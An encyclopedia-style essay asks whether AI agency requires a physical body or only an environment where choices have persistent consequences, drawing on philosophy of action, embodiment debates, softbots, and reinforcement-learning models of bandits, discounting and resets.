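# Persistent consequences and agency in AI: does an agent need a body, or only a world that its choices change?

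## Agents, environments and the claim that consequences matter

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that senses an environment and acts on it to pursue goals. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what more a system needs to count as an agent. Some hold that it needs a physical body, while others hold that a body matters only because it exposes a creature to the consequences of its actions, and that a software environment can do the same if consequences persist there.

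The same language model can work as a chatbot or run a small shop. As a chatbot, it answers a user's question, and no trace of the exchange remains. In the shop, it manages its own stock and bank balance for several months. If it buys too much in March, it has less to spend in April and a storeroom full of goods that nobody wants. Researchers have run such shops, both real and simulated. The model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, are identical in the two cases, and it has no body in either. Its surroundings differ, because the shop has a ledger and a storeroom that the model's choices alter and that the model then has to work with. It is disputed whether this turns something that was not an agent into one, or only gives an existing agent more to do.

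### The loop of sensing and acting

The standard vocabulary comes from the theory of sequential decisions. An environment is whatever an agent's actions affect and its observations come from, whether physical, digital or social. Its state is the set of facts at one moment that determine what can happen next. In the shop, these are the goods on the shelves, the bank balance, the deliveries on their way and the customers' tastes. An observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent, such as a sales report, from which it can only guess at the customers' tastes. Actions are what the agent does. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) sorts those of a language-model agent into calls to software tools, messages to people or other agents, and plain text. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action, based on what it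 has observed and remembered. A reward is a number that scores how well a step went, such as the day's profit.

In symbols, at step t the environment is in state sₜ and the agent receives an observation oₜ. With memory mₜ, it picks an action by its policy π, so that aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ). The environment then moves to a new state, sₜ₊₁, which depends on sₜ, aₜ and usually chance, and the cycle repeats. Suppose the shop has $100 on Monday and the agent orders 50 cans of lemonade at $1.50 each, leaving $25. On Tuesday a supplier offers a crate of ice cream for $60, which the agent can't afford because of Monday's order. This is a feedback loop, in which actions change the environment and the changed environment affects later actions. The missing $75 is a persistent consequence, meaning an effect that lasts beyond the moment of choice and changes what the agent later meets or can do. The chatbot that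 answers one question receives an observation and acts, but the interaction ends before its answer can affect any later action.

A language model alone only turns text into more text, so it needs further software to become an agent. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes this software, the "harness", as a loop that calls the model, a set of tools, a way of managing the text that the model sees, and guardrails. The interface to the model is stateless, meaning that the model cannot see earlier turns, so the harness has to resend the past actions, tool descriptions and instructions at each turn. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* divides the agent into the harness, a "session", which is a log of everything that has happened, and a "sandbox", in which the model can run code and edit files. If the harness crashes, a new one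 reads the log and continues from the last entry. According to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), any continuity such an agent has usually lies in the infrastructure around the model. A language-model agent is therefore the whole system of model and software, and the past belongs to that system rather than to the model alone.

### A definition that looks to the future

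The idea that an agent must face the effects of its own actions is older than language models. In the 1990s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent in their textbook as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, objected that this definition is too broad, because if the environment is whatever supplies input and takes output, then every program is an agent. Under their stricter definition, an autonomous agent belongs to an environment, which it senses and changes over time. It follows its own agenda and acts "so as to effect what it senses in the future".

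The last clause, in which "effect" means "affect", does much to distinguish agents from ordinary programs. A payroll program reads hours and prints cheques, but the cheques do not normally alter what it reads next time, so it does not meet this condition. It also fails the condition about time, because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker that a writer runs on a finished document fails for the same reasons, while one that corrects the text as the writer types may pass. A thermostat passes, since the heat it switches on changes the temperature it then measures, and so does a bacterium. Franklin and Graesser accepted these results, saying that odd things happen at the extremes of any definition, and expected others to add conditions for narrower purposes.

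They also held that a system is an agent only relative to an environment. A robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in a dark room because it can no longer sense the effects of its actions, even though the robot itself has not changed. The comparison of chatbot and shop likewise keeps the model the same and changes its surroundings.

The definition does not require a body. Franklin and Graesser's examples included programs that run in operating systems, databases and networks. The definition does require an agent's actions to affect what it senses later, but this is a weak demand. The thermostat meets it even though its heat leaks away within the hour. Even a chatbot qualifies to some degree once a conversation runs past the first reply, because its answer shapes the user's next message. A definition that counts the shopkeeper as an agent but not the chatbot needs a stronger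 requirement, one that specifies how long the effect must last and how much it must change.

### Thin and thick agency

Most definitions of an agent in current AI research are thin, meaning that they depend on what a system does and not on its inner life. They still differ. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, includes a system only if it can do most of a task independently, pursue broad objectives such as "make money", and use tools to make substantial changes to its environment, beyond conversing with users. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) notes that the terminology has not converged and adopts a minimal definition, under which any component that takes a prompt and returns a response is an agent, with or without tools. The one-question chatbot is an agent only under the second definition.

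Philosophers have mostly started from people, and their notions of agency are more demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* sets out the standard conception, on which an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. The standard theory adds that a movement is an intentional action if the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. Someone who switches on a light and so alerts a burglar has acted, because switching on the light was intentional, even though alerting the burglar was not. Some philosophers require more for fully human agency. Harry Frankfurt, for example, held that persons also have desires about which desires should move them.

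This theory gives neither side of the dispute much help. It holds that a movement is an action because of the mental states that came before it, and it sets no condition on how long the effects last. If a language model had real beliefs and intentions, its answer to a single question could be a full action. Months of running a shop would not give a model beliefs and intentions it lacked, unless living with the results is part of how a system comes to have them. Anyone who thinks persistence matters to thick agency has to argue for that link.

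In *Agency*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Pacherie (2026) points out that taking human intentional action as the model makes it difficult to say anything positive about more elementary agents. Pacherie therefore asks what minimal conditions simpler behaviour must meet to count as agency. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues gave one answer in 2009, when they described a "minimal agency" that even bacteria have. It requires no mental states, but the system must regulate its own interactions with its environment and keep itself alive through its metabolism. No present AI system meets that standard. An account of agency can thus have weak mental requirements and strong bodily ones, a difference obscured by ranking accounts on a single scale from thin to thick.

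The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton drop the single scale. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, list seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

- representing the environment, oneself and the available behaviours
- having goals and directing resources at them
- assigning expected values to behaviours
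- choosing between behaviours on that basis
- planning and monitoring sequences of actions
- learning from the gap between what one expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less without outside control

A system's scores on the seven capacities make up its "agential profile". A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle has a low profile, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the plan of a room. Having a body is not one of the seven capacities. Chai and Railton treat software that works wholly in digital environments as one class of agent and robots as another, although they expect robots to gain a firmer grasp of the physical world by acting in it. Consequences matter for the sixth capacity, learning, because a system that never observes the outcomes of its actions has nothing to compare with its expectations. But a system could score low on learning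 and still have a profile.

At a symposium in Montreal in May 2026, philosophers and AI researchers debated whether agency depends on material embodiment and reached no consensus (Facal 2026, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*). The philosopher Jeff Sebo suggested that people stop asking whether AI systems are "really" agents and ask which capacities matter for the question in hand. This advice is sound, but it does not settle the dispute about consequences, because we still have to ask whether each capacity requires that an agent's choices have consequences.

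### Two claims

The view that consequences can substitute for a body combines the claim that agency does not require a body with the claim that it does require persistent consequences. People often assert the two together, but neither follows from the other. Someone who counts any prompt-and-response component as an agent accepts the first and rejects the second. Barandiaran accepts the second but rejects the first, holding that an agent needs a living body because its actions determine whether it continues to exist.

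The two claims also need different evidence. One clear case of an agent without a body would establish the first. The second is a generalisation about all agents, so no number of supporting examples can establish it, but one clear case of an agent whose actions have no lasting effects would refute it. If a language model runs a shop well for a year, that result therefore bears mainly on the first claim. To learn about the second, an experimenter has to vary whether consequences persist, for example by comparing the shop with a copy in which stock and money return to their starting values every night.

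A definition cannot settle the matter either. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define an agent as an entity that senses and interacts with an environment continuously, and add that it need not have a body. A digital agent qualifies because its outputs influence its later inputs. Anyone who thinks that symbols get their meaning only from dealings with the physical world will reject this definition. The paper's next argument is stronger, though its conclusion is about intelligence. It holds that motivation, prediction, a grasp of causes and learning from experience each require at most an environment with consistent rules, which can be digital. The paper's example is a language-model agent that tries to earn a sum of money online by selling code fixes and small software tools. A footnote assumes that computing power and energy cost the agent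 next to nothing, so it can miss its target, but its running costs can never drive it out of business. This assumption does not weaken the claim that a body is unnecessary, but it removes one of the features that most need study to assess the claim that consequences matter.

### Four readings of "requirement"

The claim that agency "requires" a body or lasting consequences can mean at least four things, and an argument that works for one meaning may fail for another.

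On the constitutive reading, a system without the required feature is not an agent, however it behaves. Franklin and Graesser's definition requires the feedback loop in this sense, and Barandiaran's account requires metabolism. Such strong claims are open to counterexamples. For example, a voter whose ballot officials later annul has still acted, although the vote changed nothing. A defender of persistent consequences can reply that the voter's other choices over a lifetime did have lasting effects. This is reasonable, but it applies the requirement to the kind of life or environment in which the agent usually acts, rather than to each action.

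On the developmental reading, a system needs the feature in order to become an agent through learning, but may be able to do without it afterwards. This fits some kinds of AI better than others. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, contrasts reinforcement-learning agents, which acquire their policies by trial and error in an environment, with language-model agents, whose designers concentrate on prompts, tools and coordination and rely on what the model has already absorbed from text. The reading needs care in cases like AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Each game began from a fresh board, so the lasting effects of play were in what the program had learned, not in its environment. Ma and Narayanan concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent artificial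 world is hard to build. They regard this as only a practical obstacle.

On a third reading, the evidential one, a system without lasting consequences might be an agent, but nobody could tell. Observers can learn little from one chatbot answer about whether the system adjusts when things go wrong, but they can learn a good deal from several months of a shop's accounts. How much such a record proves depends on one's view of minds. Daniel Dennett holds that it is right to attribute agency to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, so for him the evidential and constitutive readings nearly merge. Realists keep them apart because they also require the right internal states. At the Montreal symposium, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi took the realist side, arguing that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and that acting like an agent does not show that a system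 is one.

The accountability reading concerns what it takes to hold a system answerable for what it did. Hu and Rong, in *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability*, begin with a 2018 case in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A court sentenced the safety driver to three years' supervised probation, Uber faced no criminal liability, and the software that had misclassified the pedestrian "received nothing". Accountability, they argue, needs what they call consequence reception: a sanction must durably change the same continuing system that acted. They say this takes a "body", but only in a functional sense, which a long-lived digital process could in principle have. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with AI engineers, likewise finds accountability incomplete when its target cannot take in consequences. Chai and Railton, who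 are more hopeful, point out that the law already fines and dissolves corporations, which have no unified mind, and expect that AI agents could learn from losing resources or freedom of action. Hu and Rong answer that operators can easily copy, reset or reassemble today's language-model agents, so a penalty has no lasting target. Yet they still call these systems agents and describe them as acting with real effects on the world, so on their account a system can fail the accountability requirement and still be an agent.

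## What counts as having a body

Hu and Rong would count a long-lived digital process as a body, while Barandiaran and colleagues require a body with a metabolism. Because these meanings differ so much, two people can disagree about whether an agent needs a body and still agree about every actual system. Much of the dispute is therefore about the word, but people who mean the same thing by "body" still disagree about whether contact with the physical world gives a system something that software cannot.

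### Robots and software robots

Most AI programs in the 1980s solved one problem after another, each given to them in symbols by a programmer. Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) that these programs had no outside world "with continuity, surprises, or ongoing history". He wanted researchers to build complete creatures that could cope with ordinary offices, where people walk about and move the furniture.

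Such a creature had to be both situated and embodied. A situated system deals with the here and now of its environment, not with an abstract description of it. An embodied system has a body, so its actions immediately affect its own sensations. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks gives an example of each without the other. An airline reservation system is situated because its responses vary as its database changes, but it has no body and deals with the world only through messages. An industrial robot that spray-paints parts has a body and must correct for gravity, but it is not situated because it cannot perceive the shape of the object in front of it and repeats the same programmed movements regardless.

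The complaint about missing history concerns situatedness. A reservation system that sells the last seat on a flight has to turn away the next customer, so its earlier actions limit what it can do later, even though it has no body. Brooks also counted Pengi, a program that played a video game, among the founding work of the new approach. Pengi tracked whichever opponent was relevant at that moment instead of keeping a record of every opponent.

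Brooks also insisted on a physical body, for two reasons. The first concerned testing. The designer of a simulation can leave out noisy sensors and slipping wheels, but a robot has to deal with them. Brooks conceded that people can simplify a physical environment too. Shakey, a robot of around 1970, worked only in bare, carefully lit rooms with specially painted blocks. The second reason concerned meaning. If each symbol in a program is defined only by other symbols, the definitions never reach anything outside the symbols, and Brooks held that only the physical world could stop this regress. The argument from meaning bears more directly on whether an agent needs a body, since testing is a matter of research method and an untested system could still be an agent.

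Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, replied that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real environments. An operating system or a database is already a real environment. Oren Etzioni's group at the University of Washington therefore built "softbots", or software robots. *Building Softbots for UNIX*, by Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, describes one named Rodney, which worked in the UNIX operating system. It acted through commands that changed the system, such as renaming or compressing a file, and sensed through commands that returned information, such as listing the files in a directory. Rodney could never have complete information about the system, and the information it had went out of date as other users logged in and renamed or deleted things.

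Mistakes there could do lasting damage. Suppose a user asks the softbot to find and delete the file called "core-dump". A planner that treats "some file is called core-dump" as an ordinary goal can achieve it by renaming the user's paper "core-dump", and then delete the paper. Etzioni and colleagues prevented this by marking some goals as things to find out without changing them. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a later version that went beyond UNIX and could send mail, transfer files and use the search tools of the early internet, much as web agents do now.

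The softbots were an answer to the argument from testing, at least for software tasks, because UNIX was not a simulation that its designers had made easy for an agent. They left the argument from meaning unanswered. Etzioni also thought it an advantage that softbots avoid the problems of perception and movement, which he considered peripheral to AI. Brooks considered them the basis of all higher intelligence, arguing that evolution took far longer to perfect them than to add reasoning. A working softbot shows that a system can pursue goals in a changing environment, and permanently alter that environment, without a robot's body, but it cannot show whether Etzioni or Brooks was right about intelligence.

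### Six senses of embodiment

Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, distinguishes six notions of embodiment, most of them more restrictive than the one before. The weakest is structural coupling, which Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues tried to define precisely in 1999. On their definition, a system is embodied in an environment if, whenever both exist, some possible states of each can change the state of the other. Neither has to be physical. This is functional embodiment, as opposed to physical embodiment, which requires a material body located in space. Franklin, whose definition of an agent appeared earlier, held that software agents are embodied in the functional sense.

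Under this definition, almost everything has a body. Quick and colleagues themselves gave the example of a granite outcrop in the Antarctic, which the wind wears away and which in turn diverts the wind. Alexander Riegler objected that every system is coupled to its environment in some way, so the definition cannot separate systems that think from those that don't. The definition also doesn't require a feedback loop, since the outcrop qualifies even if the air it diverts never comes back to it. An agent in Franklin and Graesser's sense, by contrast, has to affect what it will sense later.

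Riegler's own proposal is an example of historical embodiment, in which a system has a body if it has become competent in the environment where it developed. This excludes the rock but not software, and Riegler allowed that programs could qualify if they organised themselves instead of following an explicit design. Physical embodiment excludes software but includes the rock, along with tables and chairs, unless one also requires sensors and motors, as Brooks did. What Ziemke calls "organismoid" embodiment requires a physical body with at least some of the form and senses of a living thing, as a humanoid robot has. "Organismic" embodiment requires an actual living body that produces and maintains its own parts. Social embodiment concerns the role of bodies in interactions with others, for instance through posture and facial expression, and it does not fit neatly on a scale from weak to strong.

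Applied to five examples, the six senses give different answers:

| Sense | Thermostat | Web agent | Game character | Robot | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling | Yes | Yes, with websites | Yes, with the game world | Yes | Yes |
| Historical | No | If it learned its skills there | If it learned its skills there | If it learned its skills there | Yes, through evolution |
| Physical | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
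| Organism-like form | No | No | Only in simulation | If built like an animal | Yes |
| Living body | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Social | No | No, it exchanges only text | Partly, through gestures on screen | If its posture or gestures matter to others | Doubtful |

Hardly anyone thinks a thermostat is a better candidate for agency than a web agent, even though only the thermostat has a physical body. People who say that an agent needs a body therefore cannot be looking for physical embodiment alone.

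Ma and Narayanan argue that the computer a web agent runs on is not its body. One can move the program to different hardware and get the same result, so the hardware is not part of what the program is. This argument is sound, and it suggests what makes a robot's body different. Replacing a robot's processor with an equivalent one changes nothing, but if an engineer fits a longer arm, the same commands produce different movements and the robot has to relearn how to reach for a cup.

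These differences in meaning affect current claims about AI. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that generally intelligent agents must be embodied. Their definition of an embodied system requires sensors, actuators, a body with physical constraints and an identity that persists through time, and it covers simulated systems. A character in a physically realistic game could meet this definition, so the hypothesis is compatible with the view that an agent needs no material body.

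### Acting without moving a body

The philosophical version of the dispute is about action. Ordinary examples of action, such as pouring milk or shutting a door, involve moving one's limbs, and some philosophers have made this part of their theory. Helen Steward, for example, holds that only creatures of biological origin can move themselves. Such views count against groups as well as machines, because a company can do nothing except through the bodies of its staff. Himmelreich, in *Agency and Embodiment*, divides the view that action needs a body into three conditions:

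- The agent performs the action itself.
- The agent's body moves when it performs the action.
- The body in question is the biological one, and does not include tools that the agent controls.

In Himmelreich's counterexample, Jim wants to break the window of a garden shed. He controls a ball-shooting machine through a brain–machine interface, which turns his brain activity into commands. The machine fires and the window breaks while Jim sits still. Breaking the window this way is an action, just as throwing a stone through it would be, because the choice of tool should make no difference. Every action has an agent, and every agent has mental states. The machine has no mental states, so the agent must be Jim. But his biological body did not move, so the three conditions together imply that he is not the agent. At least one of the conditions must therefore be false.

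A critic could say that Jim's only action was to load the machine and that the broken window was a result of that action. Himmelreich answers that Jim could have loaded the machine and then decided to spare the window, so loading and breaking are separate actions. A stronger objection is that Jim's brain is part of his body and was active throughout. Himmelreich counts only a change in the space that the body visibly occupies as a movement, which excludes brain activity. This definition is fair to use against philosophers who tie action to bodily movement, but it does not rule out a different claim, that only a creature with a living body can have the mental states that action requires.

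Dropping the conditions one at a time gives three kinds of action without a body in the strict sense. In a proxy action, someone else acts on the agent's behalf, as when a spokesperson delivers a president's statement. Group actions would be proxy actions. In an extended action, the agent acts but something else moves, such as a drone or a cursor in virtual reality. In an extended movement, the thing that moves counts as part of the agent's body. Himmelreich's examples are a prosthetic limb and an artificial body that a paraplegic man controls and perceives through as if it were his own.

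All the clear cases involve a human mind, and Himmelreich leaves open whether groups have minds and so whether they are agents. On Himmelreich's argument, if a language-model agent had beliefs and intentions and sent an email because of them, the lack of bodily movement would be no reason to deny that it had acted. But the argument about Jim assumes that a machine without mental states cannot be an agent. Someone who thinks language models have no mental states can therefore accept everything Himmelreich says about bodies and still deny that these models are agents.

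### Grounding, intelligence and agency

The regress that worried Brooks has a name, the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave it in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and looks up a Chinese word in a Chinese dictionary will find only more Chinese words. To learn what any of them mean, the person needs a link to something other than words. Ma and Narayanan define grounding as the mechanism that provides such links, by giving symbols consistent, causal values based on things outside them. They agree with Brooks that intelligence needs grounding, and deny only that what lies outside the symbols has to be physical. Their argument has six steps:

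1. A system that has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience is intelligent. Ma and Narayanan check this against five published definitions of intelligence, including one that equates it with the ability to achieve goals in many environments.
2. Motivation requires the system to rank some states above others. Patterns among symbols contain no such ranking, so it has to come from what the symbols refer to.
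3. Prediction requires neither a body nor grounding, because language models predict text from its statistics.
4. Understanding causes requires the system to act and observe what changes. The environment must have consistent rules, but it can be digital.
5. Learning from experience requires a way to value outcomes and a way to reach better ones. Programs that mastered chess and Go by trial and error had both.
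6. Intelligence therefore requires grounding but not a body.

The claims that a body is unnecessary and that grounding is necessary need different support. The first requires that all four properties can occur together in a single system without a body. The program that learned Go and the model that predicts text are different systems, and Ma and Narayanan combine the properties only in their imagined agent that earns money online. To support the second claim, they need more than their first step, which says that the four properties are sufficient for intelligence. They add that prediction alone meets none of the five definitions, so an intelligent system needs something more. This works if whatever is added to prediction must be motivation, causal understanding or learning, and they assume that it must.

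A digital environment also grounds some words better than others. In the shop, "balance" is firmly linked to events, because an agent that spends too much can't pay the next supplier. "Sour" is linked more loosely. The agent can learn which drinks customers describe as sour and whether they buy them again, but it cannot taste them. This would matter less in bookkeeping than in cooking. Philosophers disagree about how far human writing can make up for the looser link. Ma and Narayanan describe both sides without taking one, because their argument requires only that grounding comes from somewhere.

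Their conclusion does not automatically extend to agency, because their definition of an agent assumes that no body is needed. To repair the argument, one can list the conditions for agency instead of those for intelligence and ask whether any of them requires a body. The repaired argument works for Franklin and Graesser's conditions and for Chai and Railton's seven capacities, but it fails for Barandiaran's conditions, which include metabolism. It will persuade only those who already define agency by what a system does.

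Ma and Narayanan's online worker might also be intelligent without being an autonomous agent as Franklin and Graesser define one. Ma and Narayanan hold that an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent, and in their example a human sets the goals. Franklin and Graesser require an agent to follow its own agenda. The same human transfers money, completes identity checks and gets the worker past websites that block bots. In Himmelreich's terms, these look like proxy actions, which the human performs with an ordinary body. The worker does not need a body of its own, but much online business still requires someone with a body.

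### The case for a physical body

Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, argues that a sense of embodiment is necessary for agency, because an agent must be able to sense and manipulate the external world. By handling things and seeing what happens, people learn to predict the results of their actions, which helps them choose actions that serve their goals. A body may also help them transfer what they have learned, because it stays the same from one task to the next. Miller cites an experiment with Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle that slides along the bottom of the screen. A program trained on the game struggled when the experimenters moved the paddle up a little, while people adapted quickly. Miller compares the program's situation to having its hand moved a metre from its usual place, whereas the people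 were still using the same hands and eyes.

This plausibly explains why a body helps, but not why an agent must have one. The 2018 experiment tested a program trained on one game. Miller also accepts that some AI models are already low-level agents, and that a system can have correspondingly limited agency in a limited world, such as a simple game. The claim is therefore about how much agency a system has. Someone who thinks that a body is unnecessary could accept it and add that agency is limited by how much there is to sense and do in a world, whether or not that world is physical.

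Other arguments appeal to the particular shape of the body. Ziemke describes a small wheeled robot whose builders set its two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears. The spacing helped the robot pick out the right sounds, so it needed less processing to respond to them. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued that people build abstract concepts from bodily experience, as when they speak of grasping an idea. If so, a system that has never held anything may understand the phrase differently or not at all. These arguments support the claim that thinking like a human requires a body like a human's, but a system with different or fewer concepts could still be an agent. Fellous and colleagues point out that the only intelligent agents everyone agrees on have bodies. This does not settle the matter either. Ma and Narayanan answer that it shows how intelligence has arisen so far and does not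 show that it must arise that way.

Some engineering definitions require interaction with the physical world. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines physical AI as the capacity to perceive physical states, represent how actions will change them and intervene through physical interfaces, using feedback to achieve objectives. A model that can explain how to pick up a glass does not qualify if it cannot estimate the glass's weight or notice it slipping. A system can qualify without having a single body. One that adjusts traffic lights across a city qualifies if it responds to the resulting traffic, as does one that controlled the magnetic fields in an experimental fusion device. The monograph classifies simulated agents as embodied AI but not as physical AI. Its definition sets the scope of an engineering field, so it gives no reason to deny that purely digital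 agents exist.

*Physical AI*, however, points to a difference that matters for agency. An experimenter can restart a simulation from a saved state, but nobody can easily and exactly undo a chemical spill or restore a broken part. Physical actions therefore tend to have lasting consequences even if nobody plans for them, while in software this depends more on what the operators save and restore. This may be the best reason to think that bodies matter to agency, but it depends on whether the agent's world gets reset, not on the body itself. Laboratory staff can put a robot's blocks back after every trial, and the owner of a database can refuse to restore old copies. In that case the software agent has to work with the results of its earlier actions, and the robot does not.

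### What a body supplies

A physical body brings at least five things together, which a software environment may supply separately or not at all:

- It closes a loop, because what the body does changes what it senses next. Rodney had such a loop through its UNIX commands.
- It is subject to consistent rules. Gravity works the same way every day, so yesterday's experience remains useful. A game or a database can enforce its rules just as strictly, although its owner can rewrite them overnight.
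- It provides rich sensation. Sight, touch and balance together carry far more detail than text. Ma and Narayanan argue that a digital environment could in principle match this, because digital samples can capture continuous signals and human senses have a limited resolution too.
- It marks a boundary between the agent and everything else. For a language-model agent, the boundary could enclose the model alone, the model and its log, or the whole harness, and an operator can start two copies from the same log.
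- It is vulnerable, since damage can weaken the agent or end its existence. A bacterium is vulnerable in this way at every moment, whereas a program with a backup may not be.

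## What makes a consequence persistent

Whether an agent's past choices continue to affect it depends on how its environment changes from one state to the next. The mathematics of sequential decisions describes these changes without specifying what the environment is made of, so it applies to both a warehouse and a database.

### Bandits and Markov decision processes

Suppose a website has to choose an advert for each page that a visitor opens. The best advert depends on the page, but the choice of advert does not affect which page comes next. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandits" of casinos. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the advert as an example, along with a clinical trial in which a doctor chooses a treatment for each new patient. If sₜ is the state at step t and aₜ is the action, a contextual bandit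 satisfies

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁)

The bar means "given", so knowing the present state and the action does not help predict the next state. The action still earns a reward, r(sₜ, aₜ), such as a click, but does not affect the environment after that.

In a Markov decision process, the probability of the next state, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), can change with the action. The state must also contain everything about the past that matters for the future, a condition known as the Markov property:

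P(sₜ₊₁ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Someone who knows a shop's stock, bank balance and pending deliveries today learns nothing more about tomorrow from its past purchases. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a medical example to distinguish contextual problems from Markov decision processes. A doctor who treats a different patient each time faces a contextual problem, because one patient's treatment does not alter the next patient's health, while a doctor who treats the same patient repeatedly faces a Markov decision process. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, draw the two problems as causal diagrams whose only important difference is an arrow from the action to the next state.

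The effect of an agent's actions on later states of its environment matters more than whether that environment has a history. For example, a street trader might decide each morning whether to sell umbrellas or sunglasses. Today's weather helps to predict tomorrow's, so the trader's world has continuity, but nothing the trader does affects the weather. If the trader starts each day with fresh goods and no debts, none of these choices has a persistent consequence in the environment.

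Whether a real task is a bandit problem also depends on how closely one examines it. Gazi and colleagues discuss phone apps that decide when to send people health messages. A designer could treat each message as a separate decision and learn which one works best in each situation. But a badly timed message may lead the user to delete the app, after which no message can work. A bandit algorithm would not account for that permanent loss.

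Gazi and colleagues point out that any process has the Markov property if its state is defined as its entire history. Under that definition, even the advert changes the next state, because the history now includes it. A consequence therefore has to change more than the history to count as persistent.

### How long effects last and how far ahead an agent looks

Suppose an agent runs a simple shop and has two options. "Sell out" gives a reward of 5 and leaves the shop empty for good, so every later reward is 0. "Restock" gives a reward of 3 and keeps the shop stocked, so the agent has the same choice at the next step. To compare the two, we need a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 3 at the next step is worth 2.7 now, and one at the step after that is worth 2.43.

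Restocking for ever is worth

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)

and selling out is worth 5. Restocking is better if 3/(1 − γ) > 5, which means that 3 > 5 − 5γ and so γ > 0.4. The agent cannot beat both options by restocking for a while and then selling out, because the value of any such plan lies between 5 and 3/(1 − γ).

Now suppose the owner refills the shop after every step, whatever the agent did. The agent can sell out every time and collect 5 + 5γ + 5γ² + …, or 5/(1 − γ). This is more than 3/(1 − γ) for every γ below 1, so selling out is always better.

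| γ | Restock for ever | Sell out, shop stays empty | Sell out every time, owner refills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5 | 8.33 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 5 | 50 |

How long an effect lasts depends on the environment, while γ is part of the agent's objective. An agent with γ = 0 sells out and then has empty shelves forever, but this permanent consequence had no influence on its choice. (Some developers deliberately train agents for short horizons as a safeguard.) An agent with γ = 0.99 in the refilled shop gives great weight to the future, but its choice today doesn't change that future. The future affects what an agent should do now only if the effects of its choice last and its objective gives weight to the time when they arrive.

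The discount factor γ can also be interpreted as the chance that the process continues after each step. Gazi and colleagues use this interpretation to convert γ into an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. At γ = 0.9 the agent in effect plans 10 steps ahead, and at the shop's threshold of 0.4 it plans fewer than two. Ending the process is different from resetting it, though. If the shop closes down, the agent loses all its future income, whereas a reset gives an agent that has sold out new goods to sell.

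### Resets

A reset returns an environment or an agent to an earlier state, which cancels the consequences of past actions. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, treat resets as a matter of degree. In their model, the environment follows its usual rules at each step with probability 1 − ε, and returns to a starting state with probability ε. If the shop follows this rule and a reset refills it, always selling out is worth 5(1 − γ(1 − ε))/(1 − γ), while restocking is still worth 3/(1 − γ). Restocking is therefore better if

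γ(1 − ε) > 0.4

With a 50% chance of a reset at each step, the agent should restock only if γ is above 0.8. If the chance of a reset is 60% or more, the agent should sell out no matter how much it values the future.

Only the product of γ and 1 − ε matters in this condition, so an agent that looks ahead only a little in a lasting world can make the same choice as one that looks far ahead in a world that resets often. An observer who sees an agent sell out cannot tell from this alone whether it disregards the future or expects a refill. This is a problem for the evidential reading of the claim about consequences, on which a long record of behaviour lets observers recognise an agent, because observers also need to know what the agent expects to last.

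Resets are normal in AI research. In reinforcement learning, Sharma and colleagues report that the environment typically resets every 100 to 1,000 steps, which corresponds to an ε between 0.001 and 0.01. Resets this frequent would hardly affect the simple shop, where the consequence of selling out appears at the next step. At ε = 0.01, the threshold for γ rises only from 0.4 to about 0.404. But at the same ε, a consequence that takes 500 steps to appear has less than a 1% chance of arriving before a reset. Whether an environment is persistent enough therefore depends on how slowly the effects develop.

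Resets also hide part of what a robot must learn. A robot that practises closing a door needs someone to open it again after each attempt. Without help, it has to learn to open the door as well. When Sharma and colleagues tested standard learning methods and methods designed for few resets on simulated tasks with few resets, both kinds struggled, and the programs often got stuck. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), a program learning to catch a ball in a cup failed without resets, even though no mistake in this task was permanent. A program that also learned to return to its starting position succeeded.

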